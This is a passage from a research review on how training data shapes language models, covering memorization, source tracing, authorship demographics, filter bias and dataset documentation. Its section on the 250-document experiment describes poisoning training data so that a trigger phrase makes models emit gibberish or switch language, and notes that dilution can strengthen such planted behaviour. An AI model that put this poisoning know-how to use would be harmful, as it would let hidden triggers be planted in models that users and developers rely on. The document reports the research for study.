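The tool also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a method that compares many small fragments did.

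Opinions are even harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the words that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. A writer could therefore have influenced the judgement without leaving a phrase that a search would find.

Both approaches need the training data, which the companies behind commercial chatbots don't disclose. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the problem "still largely unsolved".

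### Repetition and competition

Researchers can measure a text's influence directly by adding it to a corpus before training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They inserted each text up to 256 times and trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

More copies led to more memorization. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made its wording measurably more predictable, but word-for-word recall improved only with 16 or more. Larger models needed fewer copies. This fits an earlier study, cited in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), in which models produced ten times as much memorized text when their developers hadn't removed duplicates. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy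 researchers worry too much about exact copying, considers the risk small for text that appears fewer than four times.

The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorized them, but when they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorized more than usual. A writer can't control when a text comes up in training, but a page that appears in many crawls has more chances to come up late.

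Developers can weaken the link between repetition and recall. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. The developers inserted passages from old books up to 128 times and found no word-for-word recall. They also saw signs that passages from the first 9 trillion tokens left a stronger trace than those from the next 3 trillion, the opposite of the timing result in Hubble.

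A model depends less on any particular document for facts than for exact wording. When Wei and colleagues replaced identical copies of a biography with paraphrases, their larger model could still supply personal details. When there were many repetitions and the prompt gave only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on identical copies. A fact that many people have restated in their own words may therefore be easier for a model to use than one that appears in many copies of the same page.

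Models also learn common facts more easily than rare ones. Sindlinger and colleagues tested models on 7,731 facts and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. The model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia learned 20.5% of the facts with at least ten such sentences, but about 8% of the others. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, the figures were 18.8% and about 2%.

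They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of the facts each model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one half. Each model still answered correctly on more than half of those facts. The Wikipedia model lost 261 of about 660, and the other lost 52 of about 113. Some of the remaining correct answers may be good guesses, because the test was multiple choice and a model could, for example, guess a person's birthplace from their name. Still, a writer who records a fact may have little influence on whether a model gets it right, even if few other people wrote about it.

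Texts that disagree with a writer can also limit that writer's influence on a model. There is less direct evidence for this, but in the earlier experiment with text about AI, adding about 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI systems barely changed a model that had already trained on ordinary writing about AI.

### The 250-document experiment

A very small amount of text can change a model if nothing competes with it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), published in October 2025, is the largest test of this so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere poisoned training data, meaning they deliberately added harmful documents to it. The documents taught models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

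The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times with different random settings. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger to check that it otherwise behaved normally.

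With 250 documents, the planted behaviour worked at every model size. The trigger raised the output's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) by more than 200, when a rise of 50 is already noticeable. With 100 documents, the behaviour didn't work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a little more than twice as many as Willison's blog supplied to C4. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of documents predicted success much better than their share of the data did.

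Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and when they fine-tuned finished models. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that dilution can even strengthen a planted behaviour when small models are fine-tuned. In one test, adding ordinary examples for contrast raised the behaviour's rate from 0% to 72%.

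These results are hard to reconcile with Hubble, where a larger corpus weakened the effect of the inserted texts. Part of the reason may be that Souly and colleagues usually increased the size of the model along with the corpus, and larger models learn from fewer examples. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because their smaller models gave similar results when the amount of training text was halved or doubled. The task probably matters too, since all 250 documents taught one simple rule, while the Hubble models had to remember thousands of separate passages and personal details.

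The planted behaviour was also very narrow. It depended on a phrase that presumably had no special role in ordinary text, and it didn't require changing any view the model expressed. Training on more ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching version, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether either behaviour would survive post-training. The experiment shows that a text's influence needn't be proportional to its share of the training data, but 250 essays wouldn't necessarily change what a model says about religion.

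### Books that models can recite

Models can recall a lot of text from some famous books, even though no one planted it for an experiment. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000. They chose half of the books at random and picked the other half to include both popular and obscure titles.

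The researchers gave each model 50-token passages from throughout each book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only 0.5% of the time, so high probabilities are strong evidence of memorization. The table shows how much of two books each of three models could reproduce with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%. All three had trained on Books3.

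| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The *Harry Potter* book is the first in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the 200 books.

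The difference between books probably comes from text outside Books3. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, so a single copy of *Harry Potter* would be about fifty times more diluted in Llama's corpus. Llama still recalled over 200 times as much of the book at the 1% level. Its larger size must have helped, but it recalled hardly any more of *Sandman Slim* than Pythia did. Extra copies and long quotations of *Harry Potter* would explain the difference between the books, although Cooper and colleagues couldn't count them.

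Popularity alone doesn't seem to make a model memorize a book. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular old books into training data equally often, their smaller model memorized both about equally well and their larger one memorized the popular ones only slightly better. A model can also memorize passages in a book without training on the book itself if those passages appear elsewhere. Phi 4's developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete a few passages in one of the test books because they were famous quotations from sources such as the King James Bible.

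Commercial language models have also memorized books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from four of them. Such recall shows that a model has memorized a book, but not that the book influences what the model writes about other things.

### Phrases found in few books

Models could also pick up short phrases from books they can't recite. *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes research by Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and colleagues. They used an Ai2 search tool to look for expressions that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. They then measured how much of the text in bestselling self-published novels and other genre books on Amazon consisted of such expressions.

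These expressions covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 highest-earning books with a lot of text that a detector classified as AI-written. They covered 37.2% in the 200 highest-earning books with no detected AI text, and 19.1% in a set of award-winning or nominated literature.

Chakrabarty told Ai2 that one can say "with some confidence" that such an expression came from books. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because books with no detected AI text had nearly as many of these expressions. A match therefore doesn't show that a model copied anything. The two groups of bestsellers differed by 4.4 points, while bestsellers without AI text differed from literary books by 18.1 points, which suggests that genre matters more than AI use. The excess in AI-heavy books is consistent with models learning phrases from books, but it doesn't identify which authors the phrases came from.

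### The case for writing for AI

The essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stay offline are keeping their facts, values and preferences out of future models. Writing takes little effort, and Gwern would even pay to have Gwern.net included in training data. Gwern also thinks that early text could matter most, because later models may learn from synthetic text produced by earlier ones. As evidence that one writer can have an effect, Gwern cites a "Gwern" mentor character that models sometimes adopt, which the pseudonymous writer Janus traces to Gwern's early essays about GPT-3.

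Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, divides writing for AI into three aims: teaching models what you know, persuading them of what you believe, and helping them simulate you. He thinks the first is useful for now, but expects models to review evidence just as well on their own within a few years. On persuasion, he argues that if models average over what people have written, one essay will barely change the average, and if they reason for themselves, they won't need the essay. He has no practical objection to the third aim but finds it creepy.

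The evidence that writers can influence models is strongest for teaching them information, especially on subjects that few other people cover. Alexander reports that ChatGPT sometimes answers questions by referring to Alexander's own posts. This isn't a clean test, because the chatbot may have searched the web and other people often link to the blog. One post may not be enough, since the small models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained rarely learned facts that appeared in few sentences. A model would be more likely to learn the information if other people restated it in their own words.

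Alexander's time limit applies to summaries of published evidence, but not to information that nobody else has recorded. One reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments points out that the best explanations often draw on personal experience. No model, however capable, can work out what happened at a private meeting if no text describes it.

The blogger Sean Goedecke writes partly to get an early "foothold in the training data", but only so that models will pass ideas on to human readers. Goedecke agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless.

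The evidence on persuasion gives some support to that view, although the 250-document experiment shows that models don't always simply average their training text. The trigger phrase in that experiment had no competing text, whereas arguments about religion have a great deal. Alexander mentions a strategy of publishing 5,000 related novels. At 100,000 words each, they would contain about 670 million tokens, more than the 500 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI that changed a model's choices in the earlier experiment. But the researchers chose to add those stories late in training, and a novelist can't control when a model is trained on the novels. Alexander also expects developers to train models to be neutral on religion, and the earlier experiments with the dispatcher's charter show that a small amount of later training can override a large amount of earlier text.

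Some advice on writing for models has even less support. The American Scholar reports that public-relations specialists recommend clear structure and many headings, while Tyler Cowen suggests being nice to models and leaving out background they already know. None of the experiments on repetition or poisoning tested these ideas. The paraphrased-biography results suggest that restating a point in different ways may help, though it would bore human readers.

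A single writer's text could matter most when the aim is to simulate that writer, since only Gwern can supply a large sample of Gwern's style. The best current models can already recognize some authors from one text. But the "Gwern" character may also depend heavily on text by people who discuss and imitate Gwern online. Training a model without Gwern.net would show how much of the character depends on the site itself.

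According to The American Scholar, much depends on whether a writer's influence compounds or fades as models improve. If models restate an essay's argument and developers train later models on the restatements, the training data will contain the argument in many wordings, which should make it easier to learn.

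## Whose language and views the models carry

A single writer supplies a tiny share of a corpus, but a large group, such as women or the speakers of a dialect, could supply a substantial share. Critics of training data often combine three claims about such groups: that some of them write less of the corpus, that filters remove more of their text, and that models then serve or portray them worse. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a group could write little of the corpus and lose none of its text to filters, and a model might still portray its members badly because of what other people wrote about them.

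### Who wrote the text

Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 random pages from C4 were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted about 27 of the pages, or 0.03% as many as the United States. However, many people rent servers abroad, so a Nigerian blog on an American server counts as American. Lucy and colleagues avoided this problem by using the places that websites' creators mention on their "about" pages. They still found that most English-language sites came from the United States and the United Kingdom, with India third.

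Gender is harder to estimate. Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, put women's share of GPT-3's training text at 26.5%. They had no list of authors, so they chose a substitute measure for each part of the training mix:

| Part of GPT-3's training mix | Weight | Estimated share by women | Substitute measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average for patent owners, Wikipedia editors and journalists |
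| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | 31% | Women's share of Reddit users |
| Two book collections | 16% | 50% | Women's share of authors of recent books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women's share of Wikipedia editors |

The Common Crawl figure matters most but has the weakest basis. Kuntz and Silva gave equal weight to patents (13% women), Wikipedia (9%) and news (37%) because such sites are prominent among the 25 largest in C4. But they report that those 25 sites hold only about 1% of C4's text. The average also excludes personal blogs, which are the most common format in a more recent sample of Common Crawl and which Kuntz and Silva expect to lean towards female authors.

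Each ten-point increase in the Common Crawl figure would raise the total by six points. If women wrote 40% of the crawled text, their overall share would be 39%. It would reach half only if they wrote 58% of the crawled text, assuming the other rows are right, but those are uncertain too. The Reddit row measures who shared links, not who wrote the linked pages. The book row assumes the books are recent, and women wrote only 18% of the books published in 1960. Men probably wrote more of GPT-3's training text than women did, but the 26.5% estimate is far too precise. Kuntz and Silva say much the same, and argue that the amount of guesswork is a reason for disclosure.

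### A group that writes more than its share

Precel, McDonald and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case in *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine*. They estimated the share of the Pile written by Jewish Americans, using five of its collections, which include authors' names and together make up 49% of the corpus. They left out the crawled pages, which have no usable names.

The method relies on 35 surnames that are common among Jewish Americans and rare among other people. Demographers have used the list since the 1940s. Let $d$ be the fraction of authors in a collection who have one of these names, counting an author once for each document. Let $p$ be the fraction of people with the names who are Jewish, $c$ the fraction of Jewish Americans who have them, and $e$ the share that Jewish Americans would supply if they wrote in proportion to their numbers. The degree of over-representation is then

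$$R = \frac{d\,p}{c\,e}.$$

In Books3, 0.98% of the authors have a listed name. If $p = 80\%$ and $c = 11.18\%$, Jewish Americans wrote about 7.0% of the books. They make up at most 2.4% of the US population, so $R$ is at least 2.9. Less cautious values give an $R$ of 5.4.

| Collection | Authors with a listed name | Estimated share by Jewish Americans | Expected share | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
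| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.19% | 1.4–1.9% | 0.5–0.7% | 2.0–3.7 times |
| Books3 | 0.98% | 7.0–9.6% | 1.8–2.4% | 2.9–5.4 times |
| arXiv | 0.28% | 2.0–2.8% | 0.5–0.7% | 3.1–5.6 times |
| GitHub | 0.29% | 2.1–2.9% | 0.4–0.6% | 3.5–6.5 times |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 0.93% | 6.7–9.1% | 1.8–2.4% | 2.8–5.1 times |

For the medical papers, arXiv and GitHub, the expected share counts only American documents, while the name count includes authors from anywhere, so Israeli or British authors with a listed name would inflate the result. FreeLaw doesn't have this problem, and its range is similar, so the general finding looks sound. The method also assumes that Jewish Americans with these names write as much as those without them.

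Precel and colleagues compare against the whole US population, most of whom never write a medical paper or a court opinion. They suggest that high average education explains part of the result, and expect Asian Americans and Hindu Americans to be over-represented for the same reason.

Fairness researchers usually worry about groups with too little training data. A face-recognition system, for example, works worse for people who rarely appear in its training images. Precel and colleagues argue that overrepresentation in training data can also harm a group, because its members lose control of their published work without payment and may then have to compete with the resulting models for future work. Both concerns can be valid, since a group may need models that work well for its members and also need income from writing.

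The argument about past work is stronger than the one about future work because it follows directly from the use of the text. However, it hardly applies to the judges in FreeLaw, whose salaries don't depend on sales and whose opinions are not under copyright in the United States. The argument about future work needs another step, because a model that can draft contracts threatens lawyers whether or not it trained on their writing. A group's exposure therefore depends more on its members' occupations than on its share of the corpus.

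### What it would cost to pay the writers

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training data for 64 models from scratch. The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn \$3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about \$2,140 per million words.

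Even so, for most of the models, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, and for DeepSeek-V3 it would cost 6,000 times as much. The text in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost about \$9.5 billion at this rate, more than 3,000 times the \$2.75 million its developers reported for training the larger model. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the data costs of ten companies with their annual revenue. The data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the companies, and more than all of it at three.

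Good writing costs much more than this. At this rate the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost \$85,560, but its publisher spent \$32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. However, the cost of replacing a text isn't the same as its value to a developer or the price its author would accept. Most people who write online do so for reasons other than money, and a developer who had to pay by the word would buy far fewer words.

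Payment by the word would also be very unequal. The prolific writer from the earlier examples, who wrote 30 million words over 30 years, would get about \$64,000. The owner of the median website in C4 would get about \$1.50, probably less than the cost of sending it. In practice, publishers and platforms have received most of the money from licensing deals. Kandpal and Raffel note that most people whose text is in the corpora have received nothing.

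### Whose text the filters remove

Early filters removed some groups' writing at higher rates than others'. C4's developers deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete feature. Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by dialect with a classifier based on 60 million tweets and US census data. They found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

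Much of the deleted text was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

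Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 arose before the blocklist was applied, through what people put on the web, what Common Crawl fetched and what C4's other filters removed. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the pages the blocklist deleted would raise that to only about 0.11%.

Filters based on "good" examples have less visible effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Average scores were higher for larger schools and for those in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

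Each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was quadrupling the size of the school. But the effects can add up. The published coefficients imply a difference of about 13 points between two very different schools. One has 2,000 pupils and is in a fully urban county where homes cost \$800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. The other has 250 pupils and is in a county that is 80% rural, where homes cost \$100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. Still, all the factors in the analysis together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

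The subject of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. News sites with poor records for accuracy scored about the same as those with good ones, so the filter didn't measure reliability. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of "good" examples favours some people's way of writing.

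Lucy and colleagues also found larger differences by subject than by place. They tested ten filters on websites whose creators had described themselves. One set of simple rules, developed for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from legal sites. It removed 42% of the pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. By region, removal rates ranged only from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many of the removed pages seem to have been mostly pictures with short product descriptions. Such a filter can affect groups unequally without measuring anything about them, because different groups publish different kinds of pages.

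### Tests of newer filters

The most relevant recent test is by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. They measured African American English in 12 corpora and in the version of C4 without the blocklist, using the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Documents | Share in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
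| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

(The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM come from samples.)

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The dialect's share is about 30 times smaller there than in FineWeb, while the share of sport, one of the classifier's least favoured topics, is only five times smaller.

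The dialect classifier is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check texts that it had picked out of C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier's confidence was 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in which the annotators did find the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating it. If these rates held throughout C4, native speakers' writing in the dialect would make up only about 0.015% of the corpus, not counting any that the classifier missed.

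Deas and colleagues then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages in both dialects. Thirteen gave lower average scores to the pages labelled African American English. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the classifier had labelled these pages with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 about 70% of such labels were wrong. The filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which any good filter should remove. The pages labelled African American English were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens compared with 785 for the other dialect.

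A second test used text that was more certain to be in African American English, including transcripts of conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above song lyrics and tweets. But the test compared only different kinds of African American English, so it can't show whether a filter treats the dialect worse than standard English. A better test would give the filters the same content in both dialects.

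### American English as the default

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) is the fullest attempt to trace one variety of English from training data to model output. It compares American and British English using 1,813 pairs of words, such as "color" and "colour". The American spelling was more common in all six pretraining corpora examined, making up 73% of occurrences in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 87% in BookCorpus. American forms also made up 76% of occurrences in 21 post-training datasets.

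Whether that is too much depends on what we compare it with. Nayeem and Rafiei test against an even split. But the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so if everyone in both countries wrote the same amount, American forms would make up 83%. The fair figure is lower if we also count countries that mostly use British conventions, such as India, Nigeria and Australia.

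GPT-4's tokenizer uses an average of 2.27 tokens for American words such as "truck" and 2.64 for their British equivalents. Tokenizers can also spread this difference to models from other countries. StableLM-2, made by a British company, splits every word in the test exactly as GPT-4 does.

Nayeem and Rafiei separated a model's predictions from the tokenizer's effect by using pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional word and had the same number of tokens. All ten models, five before and five after post-training, gave the British version a lower probability. A model that predicts its training text accurately should do this, so the lower probability isn't a fault in itself. But the gap was larger after post-training in all five cases.

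Finally, they asked ten models questions and classified the answers as American or British. The table gives the percentage of answers classified as American for four of the models:

| Model | Formal questions | Formal, British English requested | Informal questions | Informal, British English requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
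| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

Asking for British English made a large difference in the seven bigger models but a difference of only a few points in the three smallest. This may reflect small models' weaker ability to follow instructions more than the strength of the American default.

The remaining American share is probably an overestimate. In a test on news articles, the classifier labelled about 10% of British texts as American. The models' answers were only about 50 words long, so an answer may contain no word that differs between British and American English, but the classifier still labels it as one or the other.

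### Dialect prejudice and opinions

A model that judges people by the way they write could do much more harm than one that writes "color" for a British reader. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for this bias in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave the models texts in African American English or standard English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched the African American English writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials, they chose to convict 69% of those writers, compared with 62% of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28%, compared with 23%.

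When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models trained on human feedback gave much more positive answers, but the prejudice about dialect remained. Post-training had apparently changed the models' direct answers about race without changing the underlying association. The researchers controlled the dialect, so the experiment is good evidence that dialect caused the different decisions. It doesn't show where the models learned the association. The source could be a scarcity of text in the dialect or hostile text about its speakers, for example. These models are also several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

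How a corpus portrays a group is a separate matter from how much of the text that group wrote. Dodge and colleagues asked a model trained partly on C4 to choose between people of two ethnicities in 294,000 questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. These results are consistent with the model learning the bias from C4, but Dodge and colleagues note that they haven't shown a causal link.

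Similar stereotypes can appear in many sources at once. Mother Jones' *The Internet Skews the Reality of Women (and Men) in the Workforce* (2025) reports that Berkeley researchers examined whether Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and ChatGPT show women as younger than men. Search results for many occupations now show about as many women as men, but the women often look younger. Adding more women to the data wouldn't by itself correct this age difference.

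Researchers usually study models' opinions by giving them questions from public surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions. Models trained without human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while those trained with it were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One model trained with human feedback gave Joe Biden over 99% approval, far more than any large group of Americans does. This would be expected if preference training turns a modest majority among raters into a nearly unanimous answer.

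Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group reduced the mismatch somewhat but did not remove it. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar using international surveys. Their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked for another country's view, the answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes.

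### Does a larger corpus include more kinds of people?

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a large training dataset isn't necessarily diverse. In their account, people with good internet access write more of the web. Harassment drives some people off the large platforms, and the smaller sites they move to have fewer incoming links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Developers then select pages using sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where young men are over-represented, and use blocklists to remove others. Each step favours people who already had an advantage, and collecting more text the same way doesn't correct the imbalance.

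Figures from Deas and colleagues support the view that selection narrows a corpus. FineWeb-Edu has five times as many documents as C4, but the classifier labels only about 16,000 of them as African American English, compared with 281,000 in C4. OpenWebText is another example. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents.

A larger corpus might still help a model understand a dialect, even if the dialect's share stays the same. Dolma has about the same share of African American English as the version of C4 without the blocklist, but about seven times as many documents in the dialect. This could help if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a dialect, as the 250-document experiment suggests for some simple behaviours. The model's default way of writing is more likely to depend on the share. Many users may care more about being understood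 than about whether the model writes in their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in standard English.

The main reply to Bender and colleagues is that pretraining data doesn't settle how a model behaves, because developers and users can change its behavior later. The survey results and the answers in British English support this. But Kuntz and Silva object that developers tend to correct a bias after journalists or researchers have exposed it, which leaves undiscovered biases in place. In the dialect experiment, for example, training had improved the models' answers about race but left a prejudice that nobody had tested for. Ziems and colleagues likewise argue that developers should consider people's needs at every stage, not only in post-training.

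Few of these studies separate the causes. Nayeem and Rafiei isolated the effect of a prompt by putting the same questions to the same models with and without a request for British English. They also used sentences with equal numbers of tokens, which rules out one effect of the tokenizer. But they did not retrain any model on different data, and they say that isolating the effect of post-training would take a controlled experiment. Santurkar and colleagues compared commercial models that may have differed in more than human feedback.

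Only retraining could show how much the corpus itself matters, as it did in the experiments that removed writing about AI. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist, so researchers could train the same model on each version, then test how well it interprets African American English and what it associates with people who use it. The difference might be small, since the blocklist lowers the dialect's share only from 0.11% to 0.07%. Adding a large collection of real conversations would be a stronger test, but Deas and colleagues note that few such transcripts are available online.

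## Methods for documenting who wrote a dataset

Researchers usually have to work out who wrote a corpus after its makers have released it, as in the studies of dialect and gender. Since 2018, several groups have proposed standard documents in which makers would record this information themselves. The main proposals include different questions about writers, but none specifically covers how much of the text came from the authors or websites that contributed the most.

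### What the standard documents ask about writers

A data statement describes the people who wrote and labeled the texts in a language dataset. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask dataset makers to explain why they chose the texts and to describe the writers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. They ask for similar details about the annotators who labeled the texts. The item that comes closest to showing whether a few writers dominate a dataset is the "Number of different speakers represented", where "speakers" includes writers.

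A count of writers doesn't show how much each one wrote. In one of their examples, Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 labelled tweets that researchers use to train detectors of racist and sexist posts, and reported that the tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined 16,165 tweets from the same collection. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Because of the abusive tweets from those three accounts, the effective number of authors in the whole set is at most about 40.

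A detector trained on this collection may learn to recognize three people's style and favourite subjects. When Wiegand and colleagues trained one, it scored 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from the collection but only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. The collection's narrow range of topics, such as women commenting on football, also contributed to the drop. The data statement mentions that the collectors gathered the timelines of some prolific users, which could alert a careful reader to the problem, but it gives no numbers.

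McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, revised the format after a workshop with practitioners. The third version, in Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), still asks only for the number of "language users". If writers haven't described themselves, the guide recommends using surveys of a similar population, such as Wikipedia editors, instead of guessing gender from names. Kuntz and Silva used much the same survey-based approach to estimate women's share of GPT-3's training text, but their estimate was very uncertain.

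The guide also covers datasets made entirely of synthetic text. Their makers should describe the people who wrote the generating model's training data if that information is available, which it usually isn't for commercial chatbots.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled datasheets on the documents that come with electronic components. Datasheets cover all kinds of data, including photographs and medical records. One question, which begins "Who created this dataset", refers to the team that assembled the data, not to the people who wrote it. Microsoft's template has a nearly identical question. Other questions ask whether the writers knew about the collection and consented to it, whether anyone could identify them, and whether the data contain redundancies. Makers who identify groups by age or gender should also give each group's distribution. None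 of the questions about composition or collection asks how the text is distributed among authors or domains.

Data cards are shorter, structured summaries. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them with 12 teams at a large technology company, and their paper, *Data Cards* (2022), lists 31 themes for a card to cover. The themes include the original sources, descriptive statistics, known skews and the representation of people by culture, region or economic position. A dataset maker who knew that one website dominated the data could report this as a skew, but no theme specifically requires makers to check for it. For data from online platforms, *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) provides a diagram, a list of questions and a manual for recording the errors that can arise at each step of collection.

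Researchers can also write a datasheet years after a dataset's release, as Bandy and Vincent did for BookCorpus. Bender and Friedman warn that such retrospective documents may be incomplete, because records may be missing and the dataset's makers may be unreachable or misremember details. But outsiders can find problems that the makers missed, such as the duplicate books in BookCorpus.

### Tools for corpora too large to read

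Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. They also don't want dataset creators to automate datasheets, because they hope that answering the questions by hand will lead creators to reconsider their choices. But a web crawl has too many domains to count by hand, so measuring concentration requires software.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | Blind spots |
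|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Text and web address of every document | Totals by domain or language; duplicates | A pass over the whole corpus | Missing addresses; authors |
| Search | A word or phrase | Matching documents and their number | Building and storing an index | Paraphrases; shared names |
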